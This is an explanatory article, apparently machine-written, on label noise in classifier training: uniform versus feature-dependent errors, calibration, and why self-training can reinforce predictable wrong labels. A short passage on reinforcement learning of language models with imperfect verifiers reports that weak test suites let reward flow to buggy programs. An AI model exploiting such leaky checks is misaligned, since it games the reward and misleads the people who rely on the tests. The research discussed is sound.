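# Random and feature-dependent label noise, and why confident self-training fails when wrong labels are easy to learn

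## Label noise, self-training and confidence

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative product reviews, or chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia. It learns from labeled examples, and in any large collection some of the labels are wrong. Researchers call wrong labels in training data *label noise*, whether people, hand-written rules or other models produced them. Label noise is common in medical imaging. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, mentions ambiguous images on which physicians disagree, and language software that introduces errors when it extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

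Some label errors are random, and others follow a pattern in the inputs. For example, an annotator who takes the word "cheap" for a complaint will repeatedly mislabel the same kind of review, and a model trained on those labels can learn the same mistake. The difference matters a good deal in *self-training*, where a model labels more data itself and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. Self-training can correct wrong labels or reinforce them, depending on properties of the errors that are easy to confuse with one another.

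### Ten thousand reviews and three labellers

Suppose we have 10,000 product reviews, half of them truly positive and half truly negative. The word "cheap" occurs in 1,250 of them. Most reviewers who used it were pleased with the price, so 1,000 of these reviews are positive. That leaves 4,000 positive and 4,750 negative reviews without the word. The training labels come from one of three labellers.

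Labeller A flips each review's label independently with probability 0.1. This gives 1,000 errors on average, and the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 60.

Labeller B marks every "cheap" review negative and labels all the others correctly. The "cheap" rule is right for 250 reviews and wrong for 1,000.

Labeller C marks a truly positive "cheap" review negative with probability q and makes no other errors. C's labels are all correct at q = 0 and match B's at q = 1.

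A and B make about the same number of errors, so any difference between models trained on their labels must come from where the errors lie. C allows the errors in one place to grow gradually.

### Three noise models

Here x is the input, Y is its true label and Y' is its label in the training data. A noise model is an assumption about P(Y' | Y, x), the probability of each observed label given the true label and the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out the three standard models in this form.

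*Uniform* (or symmetric) noise has a single error rate ε for everything. With c classes,

P(Y' = j | Y = i, x) = 1 − ε if j = i, and ε/(c − 1) if j ≠ i.

Labeller A is the two-class case with ε = 0.1. Learning theorists have worked with this model since the 1980s. Published noise rates can be misread because a second convention is also in use. Penso also gives a version in which a fraction ε of the labels is redrawn from all c classes, including the right one, so the share of wrong labels is only ε(c − 1)/c. Under this convention, "20% noise" with two classes means 10% wrong labels.

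Under *class-dependent* noise, the error rate depends only on the true class, so P(Y' | Y, x) = P(Y' | Y). A c × c transition matrix describes the whole process, with entry T_ij giving the probability that an item of class i receives the label j. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators who mistake trucks for automobiles in low-resolution images. Even here the assumption can easily fail, because if annotators mislabel mainly the blurred trucks, the error depends on the image as well as the class.

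Uniform noise is a special case of class-dependent noise, and both are *feature-independent*, meaning that, given the true class, the input carries no further information about whether the label is wrong. *Feature-dependent* noise, often called instance-dependent noise, drops that condition, so P(Y' | Y, x) varies with x even within a class. For example, a blurry X-ray is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a sharp one (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*). Feature-dependent noise is more realistic but harder to model. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that with K classes, the K² constants of the transition matrix become K² functions of the input, and an image can have between ten thousand and a million dimensions. This helps explain why most algorithms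 at the time dealt only with feature-independent errors, as the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found.

Labellers B and C are feature-dependent. For B, the probability that a positive review gets a negative label is 1 if it contains "cheap" and 0 if it does not. The average rate is 0.2 over all 5,000 positive reviews, and the rate for negative reviews is 0. A transition matrix with those two rates is accurate as an average, but it would be just as accurate for a labeller who marked a random fifth of all positive reviews negative, so no one could tell the two labellers apart from the matrix alone.

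### Dependence, learnability and the majority label

Label noise is feature-dependent when the errors depend on x, but knowing this does little to help predict what a model will do with the noise. That also depends on whether the model can learn the dependence and, separately, on whether the wrong label is the most common label at x.

Label errors can depend entirely on the input x without following a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose a labeller runs the text of each review through a secret cryptographic function that returns a digit from 0 to 9, and gives the wrong label whenever the digit is 7. About one label in ten is wrong. The text fully determines which labels are wrong, so the probability of an error given the review is either 0 or 1. But changing a single comma produces an unrelated digit, and no feature that a model could learn separates the mislabelled reviews from the rest.

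*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys proofs that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict certain functions of this kind, whatever form its hypotheses take, provided that some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. A moderate number of examples would in principle be enough to determine the function, but finding it would take far too long. Servedio also explains that such proofs need an unproved assumption because, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), an efficient learner would exist for any reasonable class of functions.

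A large network could still memorise the scrambled errors in its own training set, but it could not predict which new reviews the labeller would get wrong. A *learnable error* therefore means a wrong label that the model in question can predict from the input after training on limited data. For any practical learner, the scrambling labeller is equivalent to labeller A.

The phrase "the model in question" is essential to the definition. A model that only counts words can learn B's rule, but it could not learn a rule that depended on whether "cheap" came before or after "but". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) makes the same point about weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one. It says the structure of the errors has to be considered in relation to the particular strong model. In one of its set-ups, the researchers appended a sentence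 to every prompt stating the weak model's verdict, which made the labels trivial to predict, errors included, without changing them.

Benchmarks called "instance-dependent" differ in how their label errors depend on the image. Islam and colleagues degrade a picture step by step and let a pool of classifiers label the result. As the contrast drops, a dog loses its fur and snout and starts to look like a black cat, so the error has a visible cause. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on clean labels and draw a flip rate for each image from a bell curve around the intended noise rate. The classifier's probabilities for the remaining classes then determine which wrong label the image is likely to get. The image therefore affects which error occurs but not the chance of an error, since the flip rates are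 drawn without regard to it. With two classes, only one wrong label is possible, so the method would reduce to uniform noise.

There remains the matter of the *noisy majority*, the label that inputs of a certain kind receive most often. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues give a formula that settles it. Let η(x) be the probability that an input is truly positive and η'(x) the probability that its observed label is positive. Let ρ₊(x) be the probability that a truly positive input gets a negative label, and ρ₋(x) the probability of the opposite mistake. Then

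η'(x) = [1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)] η(x) + ρ₋(x).

The noisy majority is wrong wherever η(x) and η'(x) lie on opposite sides of one half. For more than two classes, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the best classifier for the noisy data is wrong at x when some other label receives a larger total contribution from all the true classes than the true label does.

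Dependence on x is not enough to bring this about. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally likely at any given x, so that ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) = ρ(x). The formula then becomes

η'(x) − ½ = [1 − 2ρ(x)] [η(x) − ½],

and as long as ρ(x) stays below one half, the majority is right everywhere, however wildly ρ varies from one input to the next. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) draws the consequence that any algorithm which approaches the best classifier for the noisy data, as the data grow, approaches the best classifier for the clean data too. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) has a general name for the favourable case. Noise is "class-preserving" if the most probable observed label at every x is also the most probable true one, and this is the weakest condition under which the best classifiers for noisy and clean data coincide.

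Lopsided errors can break the condition even at modest rates. If inputs are truly positive 60% of the time, and 30% of the positive ones are labelled negative while the negative ones are always labelled correctly, the observed share of positives is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the majority label becomes negative. Zhu and colleagues require ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) to be less than 1, which keeps the observed label informative about the true one at each x. The sum here is only 0.3, so the example meets that requirement even though the majority label changes.

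"At x" needs a gloss where inputs hardly ever repeat. A single review gets a single label, and there is no majority to speak of. What counts is the majority among reviews of a kind that the model can tell apart from others, such as those that contain "cheap". For these the labellers compare as follows, with expected numbers where chance is involved:

| Labeller | Errors depend on x | A model can learn the dependence | "Cheap" reviews labelled negative | "Cheap" reviews labelled positive |
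|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random flips) | no | nothing to learn | 325 | 925 |
| Scrambling function | yes | no | about 325 | about 925 |
| B ("cheap" means negative) | yes | yes | 1,250 | 0 |
| C (errors with probability q) | yes, if q > 0 | yes, given enough data | 250 + 1,000q | 1,000 − 1,000q |

When q is small, a model trained on the labels in row C can underestimate how often "cheap" reviews are positive and still classify them as positive.

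### The self-training loop

Self-training is one of the oldest ways of putting unlabelled data to use. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, describe the basic algorithm, which starts from a labelled set and a pool of unlabelled inputs that is usually much larger:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled set.
2. Have it predict a class for every input in the pool, with a confidence for each prediction.
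3. Keep the predictions whose confidence reaches a fixed threshold, say 0.95. They become *pseudo-labels*, and their inputs move from the pool to the training set.
4. Retrain on the original labels and the pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2. Stop when the pool is empty or nothing left in it passes the threshold.

The retraining step minimises the sum of the classifier's average loss on the original labels, its average loss on the pseudo-labels weighted by a number γ, and a penalty for complicated classifiers. No step uses the true labels. In this version, a pseudo-label is permanent once it enters the training set, but many later variants recompute the pseudo-labels in every round.

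Self-training keeps only confident predictions on the assumption that inputs of the same class form dense clusters. The boundary between classes should then run through the sparse regions between clusters, and most mistakes should fall close to that boundary, where confidence is low. Discarding the unconfident predictions would therefore remove most of the wrong ones. Amini and colleagues warn that a low confidence threshold lets in wrong labels, whereas a very high one relies too heavily on a confidence measure that a small labelled sample may have biased. The best threshold can also change from round to round. Some methods instead accept the most confident fraction of predictions and increase that fraction as training goes on. The survey also reports a "snowball" effect, in which early mistakes lead to further ones. A model's growing confidence in its own earlier mistakes is called *confirmation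 bias*.

Label noise can enter the self-training loop in two ways. The labelled set may contain errors, which the first classifier may or may not learn. The errors may also be the reason for using self-training. For example, DivideMix, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues tested, sorts the training examples by how badly the model fits their labels and treats the suspect ones as unlabelled, so that the model's predictions can replace the annotators' labels.

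### Confidence and calibration

A neural network produces one score per class, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest number, and that number is its *confidence*. Confidence has the form of a probability, but the softmax does not ensure that predictions with confidence 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

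*Calibration* is the name for that agreement. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Guo and colleagues found that a small, older network was well calibrated on a standard set of images, while a much deeper and more accurate network had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

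Calibration does not guarantee useful predictions. A model that called all 10,000 reviews positive with confidence 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Repairing calibration does not necessarily improve the choice of pseudo-labels either. Temperature scaling, the most popular repair, divides all scores by a single number fitted on held-out labels. With two classes, this does not change how predictions rank by confidence, so in self-training it has the same effect as changing the confidence threshold.

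The definition of calibration also uses the true label Y, but in practice only the noisy label Y' is available. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right and fully confident scores 90% against them and looks overconfident. Standard recalibration would then lower its confidence, even though that confidence was justified. Penso's experiments suggest that label noise disrupts calibration methods more easily than it disrupts training. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) simulated several unreliable annotators on ACSIncome, a dataset of US census records, and recalibrated classifiers to the average of the annotators' labels. This raised the calibration error against the original labels from 0.066 to 0.092. On photographs with real human labels, the same method cut the calibration error against the annotators' labels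 from 0.028 to 0.005 but worsened calibration against the reference labels.

A statement that a model is calibrated therefore means little unless one knows which labels were used to measure calibration. The direct remedy is a set of *trusted labels*, usually small, that are known to be correct. Hanada and Futami's method does not need such a set, because it estimates each annotator's error rates from how often annotators agree with one another. On ACSIncome it reduced the error to 0.008. But the method assumes that, within each true class, an annotator's error rate does not vary with the model's score. The simulated annotators satisfied this assumption by design. Feature-dependent errors may violate it, since the features that mislead the annotator may also affect the score. On the photographs, where the assumption was in doubt, the correction still improved calibration against the reference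 labels. This is encouraging but does not guarantee that the correction will work for errors like B's.

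## The view that label errors average out

The optimistic view of label noise is that wrong labels mostly cancel out. With enough examples, a model should recover the true classes without anyone finding the errors, and the main effect of noise should be that training needs more data. This view has a long history in learning theory and a good deal of experimental support.

### Random classification noise

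Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Sometimes a search misses a stash, or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. In their model, as with labeller A's uniform noise, each label is independently wrong with the same probability ε, which is below one half.

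Without noise, a learner can keep any rule that agrees with every example. A single wrong label may leave no such rule, so Angluin and Laird chose the rule with the fewest disagreements instead. To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with the observed label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

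d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε = ε + d(1 − 2ε).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at rate ε, and every other rule disagrees more often. On labeller A's 10,000 reviews, the true rule disagrees with about 1,000 labels. A rule that copies labeller B is wrong on 1,000 reviews and disagrees with about 1,800 of A's labels.

Label noise at rate ε multiplies the gap in error between good and bad rules by 1 − 2ε, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels therefore requires about sixteen times as many examples, but a learner with that many does just as well. The labels stop carrying information only when half of them are wrong. The learner doesn't need to know ε, since Angluin and Laird showed how to estimate it from the noisy examples.

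Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, although Angluin and Laird gave an efficient algorithm for one important class of logical formulas. The errors also have to be random. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with malicious errors, where an adversary chooses the corrupted examples. They cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate at or below the rate of malicious noise. A learner can thus get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy when 40% of the labels are wrong at random, while malicious errors in 10% of the examples rule out any guarantee of 90% accuracy.

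### When the majority label changes

Angluin and Laird used one error rate for everything. The previous section's formula for the noisy majority shows how far their result extends. Write 1 for positive and 0 for negative, a(x) for ρ₊(x), the chance that a true 1 is mislabelled, and b(x) for ρ₋(x), the chance that a true 0 is. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula and collecting terms gives

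P(Y' = 1 | x) − ½ = [1 − a(x) − b(x)] [P(Y = 1 | x) − ½] + [b(x) − a(x)]/2.

The best classifier predicts 1 wherever P(Y = 1 | x) is above one half. Label errors multiply the difference between this probability and one half by 1 − a(x) − b(x), which shrinks it, and then add [b(x) − a(x)]/2, which shifts the result towards 1 if b(x) is larger and towards 0 if a(x) is larger. If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the shift is zero and the difference keeps its sign, so the best classifier does not change.

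Only the cut-off at one half stays the same under this noise. With equal error rates ρ(x), *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* shows that P(Y = 1 | x) exceeds a threshold t exactly when P(Y' = 1 | x) exceeds t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). For t = 0.95, the matching threshold on the noisy labels is 0.86 if ρ(x) is 0.1 and 0.68 if it is 0.3. One can therefore recover the right class without knowing the error rate, but recovering the right confidence requires it. A model that perfectly matched the probabilities in labeller A's data would never be more than 90% confident, so a self-training threshold of 0.95 would reject all its predictions.

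Unequal rates can change the best classifier. Provided a(x) + b(x) is below 1, the observed majority is 1 only where

P(Y = 1 | x) > [½ − b(x)] / [1 − a(x) − b(x)].

When only true 1s are mislabeled, the right-hand side is 0.56 for a(x) = 0.1 and 0.71 for a(x) = 0.3. Inputs whose true probability is between one half and that value get the wrong majority label. If the input determines the true class, so that P(Y = 1 | x) is always 0 or 1, no inputs fall in that range, and the majority label is right as long as a(x) and b(x) are each below one half. If a(x) + b(x) is above 1, the shrinking factor is negative, so the more likely an input is to be a true 1, the less often it is labeled 1.

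Labeller C can change the majority label with few errors. Suppose a model's only input is whether a review contains "cheap". Of the reviews that do, 80% are positive, so the labels tie at q = 0.375. C has then mislabelled about 375 reviews, less than 4% of the total, and any further errors make "negative" the majority label. For a model that can tell pleased customers from displeased ones by the rest of the text, the majority changes only at q = 0.5. Labeller A could get almost half of all 10,000 labels wrong without changing the majority for either model.

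### Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

With more than two classes, the true label can remain the most common one even when most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how well neural networks could learn from such labels. For each correctly labelled image, they added a number of examples with random labels, then measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

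| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | over 70%, counting the top five guesses |

Even with 100 random labels for every clean one, the true label is still the most common for every digit, though by a very small margin. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels for a given digit are correct, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10.

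More data made up for the correct label's small lead over the wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues' explanation is that the effects of random labels roughly cancel within each batch of training examples.

They also tried biased noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. They made one wrong digit more common than the other wrong digits and raised its share until it equalled that of the correct digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two shares were almost equal. The results were similar whether the errors favoured digits that networks often confuse or ones they rarely confuse.

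These results were surprising in 2017 and are still the most vivid demonstration that averaging works. But the errors in them could depend only on the true class, not on the image, which matters for a later forum dispute over the paper. In most of the experiments, the same image also appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, so each image had its own majority label. Rolnick and colleagues checked whether this mattered by drawing the noisy examples from other MNIST images, and the results were essentially identical. Averaging therefore works across similar images as well as across copies of a single image.

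### Why networks fit shared patterns first

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. It can still follow the majority, partly because it learns different things at different times. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they memorised the rest.

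In another test, Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for one pass through the data. With real labels, the network got many of the same examples right every time, while with random labels the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that many real examples share simple patterns, which a network learns almost at once, and that random labels offer few. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation without much harming what the network learned from real data.

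In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and recorded the network's predictions for the mislabelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of them, but it later switched to the wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier separating two clusters of points fits the correct labels first and the wrong ones later, for any rate of random errors below one half. Each training example moves the classifier towards its own label, by an amount that depends on how far the current prediction is from that label. At the start, all predictions are about equally uncertain, so every example has a similar influence and the correctly labelled majority determines the direction in which the classifier moves. Once the classifier fits the correct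 labels, those examples lose their influence and the mislabelled ones have the larger effect. The classifier then fits the wrong labels one by one, using features peculiar to each example, which are plentiful in data with many dimensions.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters, each belonging to one true class. If training stops early enough, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The theorem allows any arrangement of errors within a cluster but limits their share of each cluster. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the limit is a quarter. Labeller B's errors make up only a tenth of all labels, but every label in a cluster of favourable "cheap" reviews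 would be wrong, which exceeds the limit.

A network first learns whatever pattern most labels support, which is the true pattern only if the errors are scattered. Early stopping therefore ends training before the network starts memorising individual labels. Liu and colleagues instead let training continue but pull the network towards its own earlier predictions. This is close to self-training, and it works to the extent that the early predictions are right.

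### Training as if there were no noise

The strongest theoretical case for the optimistic view comes from Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, a paper subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss". Unlike Angluin and Laird, they allow errors that depend on the input in any way. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal at each input with a quantity called *relative signal strength*. Let η_i(x) be the probability that x truly belongs to class i, and η'_i(x) the probability that its observed label is i. Then the relative signal strength is

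M(x) = min over j of [max_i η'_i(x) − η'_j(x)] / [max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinite. For each class j, the formula compares the lead of the most common observed label over j with the lead of the most probable true label over j, and it keeps the smallest ratio. For example, suppose a picture certainly shows a cat, and annotators call it a cat 60% of the time, a dog 30% and a ferret 10%. The lead of "cat" over "dog" drops from 1 to 0.3, so the signal strength is 0.3. If "dog" were the most common label, it would be 0. For labeller A, whose reviews are each truly positive or truly negative, it is 0.8 everywhere.

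Now suppose the signal strength is above κ for all inputs except a share s of them, and there are K classes and n training examples. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove two bounds on excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier:

- For any learning method that uses only the noisy labels, some problem of this kind leads to an expected excess error of at least (1 − 1/K)s plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).
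- Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels, as Angluin and Laird did, keeps the expected excess error below s plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, ignoring logarithms. V measures how rich the set of candidate rules is.

The bounds nearly match, so ignoring the noise is *nearly minimax optimal*, meaning that no method has a much better worst-case guarantee. The upper bound depends on substantial assumptions: the examples are independent, the candidate rules include the best classifier for the noisy labels, and training finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* cites a result by Long and Servedio that standard ways of training linear classifiers can do little better than random guessing even under uniform noise.

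Ignoring the noise is "optimal" here only in the sense that no other method does much better. The proof of the lower bound uses an input that always gets label 1, whatever its true class. Its label therefore gives no information about the true class, and every method has to guess. More data does not reduce the s term. For labeller B and a model that can read the true class from the text, s is 10%, and ignoring the noise adds the full 10% to the error rate. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had already reached a similar pair of bounds and concluded, more pessimistically, that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

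Even at very high noise rates, s can be zero. If each input has one certain true class, s is zero as long as the correct label is the most common one at every input. With ten classes, this allows almost 90% of the labels to be wrong. When Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues tried uniform noise on MNIST, a small network scored 98% with half the labels wrong, 85% with 85% wrong, and 9% with 90% wrong. For inputs that may be ambiguous, they prove that noise is always safe only if the errors at each input fall equally on all the wrong classes, though the error rate may vary from input to input.

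In practice, ignoring the noise works badly if the whole network learns from the noisy labels, because it memorises them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues therefore took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. They tested this on CIFAR-N, the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators. On the four milder ten-class versions, the classifier scored about 98.7%, more than any specialised method on the leaderboard. On the worst version, where 40% of the labels are wrong, it scored 95.7%, slightly below the leading method's 96.3%. On the 100-class version, it scored 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the leading method.

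Part of this success is due to the features. Accuracy on the worst version was 87.8% with features from a network trained only on the CIFAR images, without labels. Keeping the features fixed also mattered. When the researchers let a smaller version of DINOv2 adjust to the worst labels, its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 67.4%.

Human errors in CIFAR-N depend on the image, so the result is evidence that averaging can work despite feature-dependent noise, probably because the errors seldom change the majority. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues compared classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels and estimated that the worst labels leave at most about 4% of images without signal. Artificial errors can do more damage. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the same method scored 99.1% when the errors were uniform and 74.7% when they depended on the image.

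### Why the average error rate is not enough

Label errors average out only if the true label is the most common label among every kind of input that the model can tell apart. The overall error rate is not enough to tell whether this condition holds. Labeller C can break it with fewer than 4% of the labels wrong. The MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per correct one satisfied it even though almost 90% of the labels were wrong.

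The same problem arises in recent work on language models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, and an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, determines the reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped test results at random with probability p. If an answer deserves a reward r between 0 and 1, its expected reward becomes p + (1 − 2p)r, where 1 − 2p is the same shrinking factor as in Angluin and Laird's model. They trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on short Python problems and applied each flip to all the answers in a group at once. The average score stayed within one percentage point of noise-free training up to p = 0.2 and within about two points at p = 0.3, but dropped substantially at p = 0.4. The evidence is somewhat imprecise, since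 the uncertainty at p = 0.2 allows for a loss of almost three points.

Unequal error rates do less harm here than in classification. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the direction of learning depends on the sign of 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. This form of training compares answers with one another, so a shift that affects them all equally cancels out. A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers could still be useful if it accepted 90% of correct ones.

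However, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, so no mistake could persist. They point out that their controlled experiments do not cover verifiers with lasting blind spots. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural errors of weak test suites, which accept some faulty programs but still separate right from wrong on average. Rewards for faulty programs did not grow during training, as the theory predicts, and overall performance stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on predictable tasks.

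## The view that predictable errors are learned as if they were true

Pessimists expect that wrong labels will often form a majority, because annotators, hand-written rules and models all tend to repeat their mistakes. They argue that a model learns a repeated mistake just as it learns anything else, and that with more data it only learns the mistake more thoroughly.

### What the training loss measures

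Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each training example the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label in the data. The true label does not appear in this formula. Suppose a share r of the reviews in some group carry the label "negative", and the model gives "negative" the same probability p for all of them. The average loss in the group is

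−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = r. A model that cannot divide the group further therefore does best by reproducing the labellers' habits, whatever the reviews really say.

Among labeller B's "cheap" reviews, r is 1. A model that calls all 1,250 of them negative with 99% confidence has a total loss of about 13 on them, using natural logarithms. A model that classifies them all correctly with the same confidence has a total loss of about 4,600, nearly all of it from the 1,000 favourable reviews that B marked negative. No rule predicts labeller A's errors, so once a model's confidence matches A's 90% accuracy, it can lower its training loss further only by memorising individual reviews.

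The same difference appears in the individual steps of training. Take a simple model that adds up one weight for each word in a review. Each example changes the weights of its words in proportion to the gap between the observed label and the current prediction. If all predictions start at one half, each "cheap" review moves the weight of "cheap" by half a unit towards that review's label. Under labeller A, 925 reviews move the weight towards "positive" and 325 towards "negative", for a net change of 300 units towards "positive". Under B, all 1,250 move it towards "negative", for a change of 625 units. Under C, the net change towards "positive" is 375 − 1,000q units, which changes sign at q = 0.375, where C's labels for these reviews are evenly split.

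More data from B makes the problem worse. If a learner has seen n "cheap" reviews, all marked negative, Laplace's estimate of the chance that the next one is marked negative is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This reaches 0.95, a typical confidence threshold in self-training, after 18 reviews, and is 0.999 after 1,000.

These calculations show which predictions give the lowest loss when the model is flexible enough to express the erroneous rule and has enough examples of it, but not that every model will learn the rule.

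### What makes an error easy to learn

Rules that involve fewer features can be learned from fewer examples. When labels follow one of H candidate rules exactly, the number of examples sufficient to find a good rule grows with the logarithm of H, a standard result in learning theory. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000 rules of the form "any review with this word is negative" and about 50 million that need a pair of words. The logarithm rises from 9.2 to 17.7, so learning a pair rule takes roughly twice as many examples. The search also becomes much harder, because a learner that tried every rule would have 5,000 times as many to try. The scrambling function from the first section is an extreme case, because its output depends on every character of the text.

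The rule must also apply to many examples. If only five reviews contained "cheap", B's mistakes would move the word's weight by 2.5 units at the first step instead of 625. A large network could still memorise the five labels, but it might well do so through other unusual details of those reviews and then classify the next "cheap" review correctly.

How easily a model learns an error also depends on the features it already has. A language model trained on a lot of text probably represents whether an answer is long, polite or confident. If annotators overrate confident answers, this model only has to give more weight to a feature it already has, whereas a model trained from scratch would first have to learn that feature. Pretraining also makes the true classes easier to learn, which is why fixed features worked so well for Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues. The net effect depends on whether the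 existing features match the truth or the error more closely.

A model often learns the truth before it learns predictable errors. B's labels agree with the reviewer's real opinion nine times out of ten, so the rule that fits them best is "follow the opinion, except in reviews with 'cheap'". A model that stops training early, or is heavily penalized for complexity, may never learn the exception. But the errors are easier to learn than the truth when annotators replace a difficult question with an easy one. For example, someone who cannot check a proof and judges it by its length produces labels that are easier to predict than correct ones would be.

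### Wrong labels that a network can predict

How much real label noise is of this kind? Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, devised a test. Suppose that errors depended only on the true class. To predict the label of a new image, a network could then do no better than work out the true class and name the label that this class most often receives. Nothing else in the image would help. The network's error rate, measured against the noisy labels, could not be lower than

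1 − Σ_i w_i max_j T_ij,

apart from sampling error. Here w_i is the share of images in class i, and T is the transition matrix.

Chen and colleagues applied this to Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, in 14 classes, with labels taken from the text around each picture. They used a subset with corrected labels to estimate w and T, which gave a minimum error of 38.2%. They then trained a standard image network on half a million pictures, and its predictions differed from the noisy labels of the rest only 16.1% of the time. If label errors depended only on the class, a gap this large would have a probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

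That figure depends on the estimates being exact and the pictures being independent, and online shops may well reuse photographs. The size of the gap is better evidence, because the estimates would have to be badly wrong to account for 22 percentage points.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* estimates that about 38% of the labels in Clothing1M are wrong. The network matched 84% of the labels on pictures outside its training set. Even if it matched all the correct labels, which make up 62% of the total, the other 22% of the total must be wrong labels that it predicted. By this estimate, an ordinary network could learn to predict more than half of the wrong labels.

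### Training on such errors

To study what happens during training, Chen and colleagues made artificial errors of the same general type. They trained a network on correct labels and averaged its predictions over all of training. Then they picked the images with the highest average probability for some wrong class and relabelled them as that class, so an "8" that looks like a "6" would be labelled "6".

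They compared these errors with an equal number of uniform ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The network fitted the feature-dependent labels more easily, so its accuracy on the training labels was higher, but its best accuracy on correctly labelled test images was much lower. The early phase in which a network learns the true pattern still occurred but was weaker. On MNIST, test accuracy began to fall almost at once, so early stopping could preserve little.

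The table gives the final test accuracy for standard training and the accuracy after a correction method that Chen and colleagues proposed. The method averages a network's predictions for each training image throughout training, trains a new network on the averages, and repeats.

| Wrong labels | MNIST, standard | MNIST, corrected | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
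| 10% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
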